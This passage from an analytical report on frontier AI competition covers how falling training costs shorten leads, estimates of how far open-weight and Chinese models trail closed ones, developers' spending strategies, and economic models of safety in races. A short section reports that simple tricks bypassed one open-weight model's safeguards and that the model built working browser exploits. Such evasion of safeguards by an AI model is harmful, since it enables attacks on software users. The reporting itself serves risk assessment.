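- The amount of uncertainty matters less than how it gets resolved. If time alone will reveal how large a market is, both firms have some reason to wait, though each may still fear being second. If only a real attempt will reveal it, each has a reason to let the other try, and a successful attempt can remove that reason overnight.

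## How do falling costs shorten a lead, and how long are leads now?

Cheaper training helps followers catch up (the access effect), but it also helps the leader advance (the performance effect). A developer can therefore stay in front for years even as each of its models' capabilities spreads to others.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* illustrates this with an imaginary "Capability X", which a model gains once its performance passes a certain level. A large company, a smaller company and an individual each have a fixed budget. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches Capability X first, then the smaller one, and eventually the individual. By then the large company's models are far beyond that level and may have a Capability Y that nobody else has. If Capability X is dangerous, the large company will usually discover this first.

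### How long a budget advantage lasts

Suppose the leader spends K to reach a new capability. The cost of matching it then falls at a continuous rate c, so after t years it is K × e^(−ct). A follower has a budget of B, which grows at a rate b. It can afford the capability when its budget equals the cost:

B × e^(bt) = K × e^(−ct).

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for t gives the lead in years:

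ln(K/B)/(b + c).

The values in the table below are in months and are original calculations from this formula. They use the low, central and high rates from the discussion of catch-up costs. Budgets are constant in every column except the last.

| Cost of matching falls by | Follower has a third of the leader's budget | A tenth | A hundredth | A tenth, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 12 | 25 | 50 | 15 |
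| 13 times a year | 5 | 11 | 22 | 8 |
| 16 times a year | 5 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| 60 times a year | 3 | 7 | 13 | 6 |

A lead is proportional to the logarithm of the budget gap, so a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget takes only twice as long to catch up as one with a tenth. The catch-up rate matters more. If costs fall 16-fold a year instead of 3-fold, every lead over a follower with a constant budget shrinks by 60 percent.

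The formula gives the date when a follower can pay for the training run. The follower may prefer to wait longer before starting, as the build rule often implies, and the run then takes more time. But a leader can lose its lead immediately if it publishes its weights or somebody steals them.

One pair of models suggests that catching up can be faster than the central estimate implies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. If the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, the formula gives a lead of almost 13 months. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only about two points lower on Epoch AI's capability index. But Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and Kimi K2.5 hadn't fully caught up. Distillation, if Moonshot used any, would also have shortened the wait.

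When costs fall at a steady rate, leads stay the same length as long as the two budgets stay in proportion. If the leader's budget grows at a rate k, faster than the follower's rate b, each new capability starts out further beyond what the follower can afford. With costs falling at a rate c, the lead then grows by (k − b)/(b + c) years every year. For example, if the leader triples its spending annually, the follower's budget stays flat and costs fall 13-fold a year, the follower has to wait about five months longer to afford each year's new capabilities than it did for the previous year's. Leads shrink only if costs fall faster than before or followers find more money.

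### The same gap, but a shorter lead

Faster progress shortens the lead even if the follower never gets closer in capability. Suppose a model's score rises by a fixed number of points whenever its effective compute doubles, which is roughly how capability indexes behave. If a leader always spends ten times as much as its follower and both use the same methods, the leader always has ten times the effective compute, so the capability gap between them never changes.

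With constant budgets, both developers improve at a speed proportional to c. If costs start falling 16-fold a year instead of 3-fold, both improve about 2.5 times as fast, and the follower crosses the same gap in 10 months instead of 25. The leader's models are still better by the same margin, so its customers have no new reason to leave, but a competitor can match what its newest model does today much sooner.

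### Could the gap itself close?

The MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that it will. "Meek" models are those that developers train on small, fixed budgets. In the paper's example, one developer always spends $1,000 on training. The leader also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. For both, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold.

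They measure performance by the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text. Loss falls with effective compute C according to

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155).

No amount of compute can remove the 1.7. A tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest of the loss by about 30 percent, so each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. The difference in loss between the two developers grows for about three years and then shrinks towards zero. By year ten, according to a calculation from the formula, the leader outspends the small developer more than 300,000-fold, but its advantage in loss is less than half its peak.

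The three-year figure depends heavily on the estimate of how quickly returns diminish. With an older estimate, Gundlach and colleagues find that the peak comes after about ten years.

The lead in months grows in this model. The leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year and the small developer's only 3.9-fold, so the small developer needs almost twice as long to reach any given level. It reaches the leader's fifth-year level after nearly ten years, and the leader's tenth-year level after more than nineteen. The gap in loss closes only because being many years behind makes less and less difference to the loss.

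Whether it also makes less difference in practice depends on the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up partly by the same researchers, divides performance measures into "meek" ones, on which cheap models eventually catch up, and "mighty" ones, on which they don't. It proves that any measure with an upper limit is meek. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

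Whether a lead shrinks can depend on how the skill is measured. A test score can't exceed 100 percent, so cheap models will eventually score close to the best ones. But a customer who needs a model to work unattended may care about how often it fails. Halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, and the richer developer can keep halving it after the poorer one has run out of money. The length of task a model can complete has no obvious upper limit either.

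In chess, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. A better chess program therefore gives its owner no further advantage over human players, though it still gives an advantage over other programs.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* accepts that cheap models catch up where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s. But it predicts that the biggest spenders will keep discovering new capabilities for as long as extra performance is useful. They may also keep their profits where people compete directly, as in financial trading and lawsuits, because a small advantage can decide who wins. Gundlach and colleagues concede part of this. They treat training as learning to imitate a fixed body of human text, and are unsure whether their argument holds for models trained with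 reinforcement learning or on data they generate themselves. Frontier developers now rely heavily on both.

The data in the 2025 paper are inconclusive. The best model that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens (short pieces of text) came much closer to the overall leader on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But among models of a fixed size, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow.

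The argument for convergence seems right about most individual capabilities but wrong about the frontier as a whole. Individual capabilities may matter more for safety. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some harms depend mainly on whether a model passes a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. A better model adds little to that danger, so the leader's advantage doesn't help much once many others pass the threshold. Other harms, such as attacks on defenders who respond with their own AI, depend on who has the better model.

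### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to study because anyone can test them. Estimates of how far they trail closed models vary with both the method and the date.

| Comparison | Date | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Closed over open-weight, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Closed over open-weight, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
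| Closed over open-weight, public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Closed over open-weight, private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Closed over open-weight, cyber tests | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Closed over open-weight, cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| US over Chinese, general index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Between the top two developers, general index | November 2026 | About a week, by release date |

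In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long the best open-weight models took to match the best closed models' scores on its capability index. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. Open-weight models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in mid-2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 briefly matched the best closed model.

Epoch AI used a different method for its May 2026 update. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open-weight model available and measured how long ago a closed model had first exceeded its capability level. The average lag was four months, and the average capability gap was 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11.

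The rise from about three months to four is weak evidence that the lead is growing, because both the method and the period changed. The rule for ties affects the estimate more. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model must instead score higher, the estimated lead in early 2026 becomes six months.

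Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows why the rule makes such a difference. It scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Closed models had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 153.5, so on the scores alone Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. But each score is uncertain by several points in either direction, so a two-point difference may mean nothing, and Epoch AI's usual rule treats such models as tied. The rule is statistically reasonable, but it shortens the measured lead, most of all for models that few people have tested.

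Estimates of the lead differ even more between public and private benchmarks. Developers can study the questions in a public benchmark but not those in a private one. Across 17 benchmarks, measured by how long the first open-weight model took to reach a score after a closed model had, open-weight models in 2026 were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Both leads were shortest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and have grown since.

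### How far behind are Chinese models?

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The longest lead was again GPT-4's, at 14 months, and the shortest was four months.

This lead is twice as long as the one Epoch AI found for open-weight models over much the same period, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. There are two likely reasons. The Chinese comparison used a stricter rule, counting models as tied only if their scores were within one point. It also left out Meta's Llama models, which are American and were among the best open-weight models of 2023 and 2024.

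The most thorough look at a later Chinese model is *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by a writer who uses the name scaling01. It covers Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, which beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. It found that Kimi K3's lag behind the US frontier depended on the index. The lag was only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short coding problems, but 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary estimate of the model's score on Epoch AI's index.

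These figures show how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. People who worry about a new capability need a forecast of when followers will have it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. scaling01 extended the trend for Chinese models and estimated that they would match it in March 2027, a lead of 11 months, with a range of about 9 to 14. Using only the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai, the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, lowered the central estimate to less than nine months.

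The forecast lag is much longer than the backward-looking one because Mythos Preview was far ahead of Kimi K3 and the Chinese trend was no steeper than the American one. The forecast depends on a score for Mythos Preview that scaling01 had to estimate from Anthropic's own index, so it is less reliable than the backward-looking figure, though more useful to know.

### A capability that spread in about five months

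In computer security, followers seem to have caught up with Mythos Preview much sooner. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic describe it as the first model that could build sophisticated, complete cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic gave it to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By September, the researchers judged that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests.

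Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in making open-weight models look dangerous, but Epoch AI's own experiment supports the claim about ability. In that experiment, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Broader measurements of cyber ability give similar leads. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open and closed models on individual hacking tasks and simulated networks. It found that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3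 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The October figure isn't evidence that the lead had started growing again, because the two organisations used different tests, and a backward-looking lag grows by a month every month until a follower releases something better. Counting back six or seven months from mid-October gives March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. GLM-5.3 was available by 21 August, when Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote about it in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. If it matched Mythos Preview, Anthropic's lead was at most four and a half months from announcement to release. Measured from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got access to a version of Mythos Preview, the lead would be closer to six months.

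Even six months is much less than the 11 months that scaling01 forecast for general ability. Followers may put more effort into some skills than others, so a general index can be a poor guide to how long only the leader will have a particular dangerous capability.

### The gap between the top two developers

The leader's closest rivals are much nearer. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, according to Epoch AI.

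That makes a lead of about a week, but release dates are too crude to measure such a short gap. Both companies probably finished training their models well before releasing them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, so either company could have been first by a month or more without outsiders knowing. A tie on an overall index can also hide a substantial lead in one skill. We can conclude from this evidence that the two are within weeks of each other in general ability, but not which of them is ahead.

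Google was a little further back. Its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then scored 8 points higher, a gap as large as the average one between closed and open-weight models in early 2026.

Anthropic or OpenAI may therefore have only weeks for evaluation. Their lead over open-weight models is longer, and it determines how soon people can use a capability without any company being able to stop them.

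### What the measurements miss

Leading developers don't release everything they train. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Followers can keep models secret too, but open-weight developers have less reason to, because they attract users by releasing their best work. Comparing released models therefore probably understates how far ahead the leaders are in development. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 looked so strong partly because American developers were holding back their best models, and says those developers' more thorough safety testing could delay releases by about a month.

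Comparing released models is still the right choice for some purposes, such as judging the danger from outside attackers, who can't use a model that stays inside a company. The lead in development matters more to a government that wants to know which country will first have AI that speeds up research.

Training towards benchmarks also makes followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch AI considers this a plausible reason that open-weight models do worse on private tests. But the 8-to-10-month gap on private tests could be somewhat too high. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. Some supposedly private questions have also passed through closed developers' systems, which may have helped closed models reach a given score earlier.

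Benchmarks leave out some skills. The 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported for Kimi K3 included no cyber or biology tests and no serious mathematics. Early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, put K3 behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Most benchmarks also ignore how much a model costs to run and how many copies its developer can run at once. That omission favours followers with fewer chips.

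Cloutier and colleagues warn against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of tests, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular period. Once the leader and its followers all score close to 100 percent, the lead seems to vanish, as Fogelson and colleagues' theorem predicts for any measure with an upper limit. An index that keeps adding harder tests reduces this problem, but only if people run the new tests on followers' models too. In October 2025, Epoch AI noted that the latest lead probably looked too long because some of the newest open-weight models didn't yet have scores.

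Most of these biases make leads look shorter than they are. So for general ability, the best open-weight models are probably six to ten months behind the best closed models on the market, rather than the three or four months in Epoch AI's headline figures.

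## Who waits and who builds in practice?

In theory, a developer should wait if it loses little revenue by waiting and no close rival is about to enter. In 2025, one of the world's largest companies said it was deliberately waiting, partly because of cost.

### Microsoft's "very tight second"

In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told CNBC that Microsoft deliberately built its models three to six months behind the frontier. He said that waiting made it cheaper to build a model for a specific use, and that the strategy was "to really play a very tight second". According to Slashdot's *Microsoft AI Chief Sees Advantage in Building Models*, he thought building the best model first would be "very, very expensive" and would duplicate work unnecessarily.

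The arithmetic supports him. If the computing bill for matching a model falls 13-fold a year, the central rate from earlier, waiting three months cuts it by 47 percent and six months by 72 percent. Even at 3-fold a year, the savings are 24 and 42 percent.

Microsoft was an unusual follower because it had rights to OpenAI's models and used them in its cloud business, so it gave up little revenue while its own models lagged. Under the build rule, a company that would earn almost nothing extra from its own frontier model should keep waiting, however slowly costs fall. Microsoft also wasn't entirely free to choose. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the deal with OpenAI had set clear limits on what Suleyman could do when he joined in 2024.

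Microsoft's strategy changed soon after it became less dependent on OpenAI. The company announced a superintelligence team in November 2025. By April 2026, Suleyman was saying "We must deliver the absolute frontier" and targeting 2027 (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027*, 2026). Microsoft's new need for an alternative to OpenAI's models explains the reversal better than cost alone, since the cost of catching up was still falling. Suleyman had hinted at this need in 2025, when he called self-sufficiency in AI "absolutely mission-critical" in the long term.

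In June 2026 Microsoft's AI chief told Semafor that the company's models were "neck and neck" with what had been the state of the art "just a few months ago" (Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*). Microsoft had reversed its stated strategy of staying behind the leading models, but it still trailed them by about as much as it had once planned.

### Followers that are short of chips

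When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it said the model was three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Suleyman had described the same lag as a strategy, but DeepSeek had far less choice about it.

US export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and China's own chip production is behind. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The paper examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference. These developers could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the output of the leaders' models.

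Small developers probably won't close the gap by inventing better methods. A shortage of compute pushes them towards efficient ideas, and DeepSeek has produced several. But testing ideas takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI and Google, which have plenty, developed many of the most important innovations.

Copying works faster. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers released their own within months, some using several times less training compute. But leaders can copy followers too, especially followers that publish their weights. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run.

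The measured leads show little sign of deliberate waiting. If the best open-weight models are six to ten months behind, reproducing the method and doing a training run could account for most of the delay. A follower that first waited several months for lower costs would usually be further behind.

Followers gain most from training on a leader's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. A model with 32 billion weights, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's own R1 model, scored 73 percent on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 80 percent. A model with 1.5 billion weights, trained the same way, scored only 29 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the technique can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, which is enough to narrow a tenfold gap but not to close it.

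In early 2025, Z.ai was putting most of its money into research compute, whereas a company waiting for cheaper computing would run a few small experiments and keep most of its money. The Chinese developers seem to build as fast as their chips allow, then sell what they have at a low price. The low price may still be a choice, since a developer can make money from cheap models without ever reaching the frontier.

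### Leaders spend more as costs fall

Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent 58 percent of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from 48 percent in the second (TMTPost, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, 2026).

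Anthropic has also committed to spending far into the future. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that its purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion by November 2026, nearly all for computing. That is 11 times its annualised revenue, and about half of it falls due after 2030. A company that valued the option to wait would avoid contracts like these. Some of this computing will serve customers instead of training new models, so the total overstates Anthropic's bet on the frontier.

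Spending is rising fast even though the cost of any given capability is falling sharply. If the same work costs a thirteenth as much after a year, customers have to buy 13 times as much of it to keep total spending level and 39 times as much to triple it.

In an essay prompted by DeepSeek's success, Epoch AI gave two reasons why demand can grow that much. The first is the performance effect, which makes large training runs a better investment. The second is substitution. When AI gets cheaper, companies shift spending to it from other things, above all human labour.

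Neither effect has to last. The cost of computing fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew faster than the economy for decades, reached about 1 percent of US output in 2000, and then declined as a share of output. People who already own a good phone have little use for a second. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this decline if it can do most human work, because wages make up about 60 percent of US output and computing hardware only about 0.6 percent. If AI stalled at the level of a good chatbot, better methods would eventually reduce spending.

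The rebound also hurts followers. The build rule assumes computing gets cheaper for a developer that waits, but if others' demand grows faster than supply, chip rents rise and the developer loses part of that saving. In April 2026, Axios reported that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and still not buy enough computing to meet demand.

### What a developer gains by being early

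The most obvious reward is revenue earned before prices fall. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. Price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, or 5 percent of the second quarter's total. That is a small loss for a market where the price of a fixed capability falls 13-fold a year. Leaders avoid most of that fall by moving customers to better models, which a follower selling last year's capability can't do.

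The best evidence for an early-mover advantage comes from contracts for chips and power, which Anthropic was late to sign. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was spending somewhat less than some rivals. He had earlier accused unnamed competitors of taking too much risk. Investors approved at first. Axios reported in April that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because of its heavy spending. Then demand for Claude exceeded Anthropic's capacity. Kim argued in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that underestimating this demand would hurt Anthropic.

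Anthropic paid more for buying some of its compute late. About $5 billion of its third-quarter compute bill was for short-term capacity, which the company said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. The reported figures don't include the exact premium, but if it was 25 percent, buying late cost the company about $1 billion in a single quarter, more than its $567 million operating loss. In return for the premium, Anthropic kept the freedom to buy less if demand disappointed, so its caution may not have been a mistake.

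The rapid turnover on OpenRouter suggests that switching costs give early developers less protection than they might hope for. But most of Claude's users don't reach it through OpenRouter, and an early lead is probably worth more with large companies than with independent programmers, because large companies switch more slowly.

User data is harder to judge, because developers don't publish how much it improves their models. A leader with many customers can see where its model fails, but a follower can get some useful data just by being a customer. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from interactions with Claude. For comparison, about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's ability to other models.

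Staff learn by doing large training runs, and the leading companies can afford to keep those staff. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Some researchers eventually take what they know to competitors, so a leader can't fully protect the head start it gets from experience.

### AI that speeds up its owner's research

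These rewards help a developer pay for its next model. Research automation might also help it build that model more quickly. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, as both an enormous source of revenue and the tool speeding up AI research. If the leader has the best agents and the most chips to run them on, each advance could bring the next one sooner.

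OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures. In October 2026, agents completed without human help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The success rate was 79 percent for watching training runs for problems but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for users.

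These numbers describe the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they choose. The success rate would rise even with the same agents if researchers learned to hand over only suitable work, and it would understate the agents' improvement if researchers started handing over harder tasks.

Researchers clearly value the tools. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and said they would give up 30 percent of their team's compute to keep frontier coding agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Taken literally, that answer means a team with 70 chips and agents does as well as one with 100 chips and no agents, so agents are worth about 43 percent more compute. OpenAI's compute spending grows by that much roughly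 every four months anyway. The survey question was also hypothetical, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

*My picture of the present in AI*, written in the spring of 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering from AI tools at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6-fold, up from 1.4-fold at the start of the year. If engineering takes up half the time of a research project and nothing else gets faster, a 1.6-fold speed-up makes the whole project 1.23 times as fast. Over a year, a rival with no such tools would fall almost three months further behind, but a rival whose tools gave a 1.4-fold speed-up would fall only about three weeks further behind.

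How much AI tools affect a lead depends on how far the leader's tools are ahead of its rivals', and rivals can often rent the same tools. DeepSeek's engineers may not be able to use an internal OpenAI model, but they can use other models to write some of their code.

Agents are still bad at inventing. Epoch AI gave models the resources to look for a new training method and compared the results with a recent human invention the models hadn't seen, in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after experiments costing thousands of dollars. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

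In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Both tests cover very few problems, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&amp;D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

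An agent that can implement methods but can't invent them may help a follower more than a leader. A follower mostly has to reproduce methods that others have shown to work, and much of that is engineering, while a leader has to find new methods. On present evidence, research automation could therefore shorten leads for a while, as long as followers have agents nearly as good as the leaders'.

Leads would not necessarily grow if agents learned to invent. If a developer's speed depends only on how capable its own models are, a follower six months behind will go through the same acceleration as the leader, six months later. The lead stays at six months, but the capability gap widens because the leader now makes more progress in that time.

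The lead can grow only if the leader has something that the follower will still lack when it reaches the same capability. This is most likely computing power. An OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day, or about $600,000 in a working year. A junior researcher at DeepSeek earns $100,000 to $200,000, so the same amount of AI at list prices would cost three to six times their salary. The gap may be growing quickly, since OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. As AI gets cheaper, a follower will eventually be able to afford today's level of use, but by then the leader will be using much more.

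Leaders can also keep their best models to themselves. Followers then can't rent those models as agents or learn from their outputs. This is probably the most direct way for research automation to lengthen a lead, and developers could withhold models for reasons unrelated to competition, such as safety.

### How to tell choice from necessity

A lag of a few months is consistent with deliberate waiting, a chip shortage or simply slow work. Other observations separate the explanations better.

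| What to observe | Waiting by choice | Waiting by necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the follower already has | Some could train a frontier model but do other work | Nearly all are busy, and it looks for more |
| Response to a new supply of chips | Plans hardly change | A larger training run starts soon |
| Spending on experiments | Low until a planned date | High all along |
| Response to losing access to a leader's models | Starts to build if it had relied on them | Little change, or slower progress |

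Microsoft in 2025 is the best example of a company waiting by choice. It owned many of Nvidia's chips and wasn't using them to develop state-of-the-art models. But its behaviour also fits the last row, and a follower that waits because it can use somebody else's frontier model isn't following the simple cost-saving strategy that Suleyman described. The Chinese developers look much more like the right-hand column. Loosening export controls would provide the strongest test. If DeepSeek or Moonshot could then buy all the chips it could afford and still trained at the same pace, the case that it was waiting deliberately would be much more convincing.

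Companies' announcements are weaker evidence, because companies have reasons to say things that aren't quite true. A company that can't keep up would like customers to think it is being prudent, and one seeking investors or staff would like them to think it will soon lead. A company may also announce plans to influence when a rival builds, since that can depend on what the rival expects others to do.

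Statements are also easy to reverse. In July 2024 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published the essay *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta reportedly planned to keep its next generation of models closed at first and offer open versions "eventually".

DeepSeek's statement about V4 is more credible than most, since a company gains little by exaggerating how far behind it is. Its true lag may well be longer than three to six months. For the leaders, contracts are better evidence than interviews, because a company can't undo a contract by changing what it says in public. Amodei's public caution about spending was sincere as far as anyone can tell, but nine months later his company had promised to pay for $900 billion worth of computing.

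## Do competitors spend a lead on safety?

A developer that is six months ahead of its rivals could use the time to make its model safer or to get further ahead. The theory of investment doesn't settle which the developer will do, because it includes only the losses of the company that invests. If an advanced AI system caused a catastrophe, the developer's rivals and everyone else would suffer too.

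Several economists and political scientists have added this shared danger to models of races. These models can show which assumptions make a developer careful or reckless, but they use invented numbers, so they can't predict how long a company will spend on testing.

### How much caution a lead can buy

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known early model in 2016. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) summarise it in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest performance wins and builds the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

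Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. A disaster leaves both with nothing. If the rival wins safely, a team loses a share e of what winning would have been worth, where e measures the enmity between them. When the leader chooses a safety level of s, its rival can overtake it only by choosing less than s − d. The rival will accept defeat as long as (1 − e) × s is at least s − d. By an original calculation from this set-up, the leader can therefore afford a safety level of up to

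d/e.

With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level can't go above 0.3, so the chance of disaster is at least 70 percent. With the same lead, the safety level can reach 0.6 if e is 0.5, and the leader can be completely safe if e is 0.3.

The leader in this model is willing to spend its whole lead on safety because winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly. AI companies earn more when their systems are further ahead, so this assumption overstates their willingness to give up a lead.

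Armstrong and colleagues also found that if teams are rivalrous enough, the danger rises as they learn more about each other's capabilities. Emery and colleagues trace this to the assumption that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. When they added luck to the model, teams that discovered they were close cut corners on safety, while teams that discovered they were far apart competed less. The more luck mattered, the more the second effect tended to outweigh the first, and public knowledge of capabilities often made the race safer.

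They also considered disasters caused by the losers' systems. The danger is greater in that case, because losers tend to be weaker teams that take more risks, and because each team relies partly on the others to be careful.

A team can only react to what it believes about its rivals, and those beliefs may be out of date. Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, and the American government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Emery and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

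*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain knowledge over time, and the state that is behind can catch up. In each period, a state can wait to understand the technology better, deploy a powerful but risky version, or deploy a weaker and safer one.

Catching up makes the race more dangerous if enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, because the laggard takes no great risks until it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, catching up makes the race safer, because the laggard gambles while it is behind. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are level have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind give up, but one slightly behind may be tempted to take a shortcut.

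They also found that safety research can increase the total risk. If a reckless version of the technology becomes somewhat safer, a state may deploy it instead of the cautious version. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the total risk.

Both of these 2022 papers are preliminary drafts. Their most useful suggestion for AI is that shorter leads aren't always more dangerous.

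### When the size of the catastrophe doesn't matter

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a greater danger may not make competitors more careful.

Two countries or companies can each deploy an AGI worth V. Deploying it costs I and goes well with probability π. If it goes badly, both suffer a loss of D, no matter who deployed it. If it goes well, the follower gets a share S of the value and the leader gets the rest. Their expected payoffs are:

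- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A developer would rather lead than follow if the first payoff is larger. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels out of the comparison. Leading becomes the better choice once V exceeds
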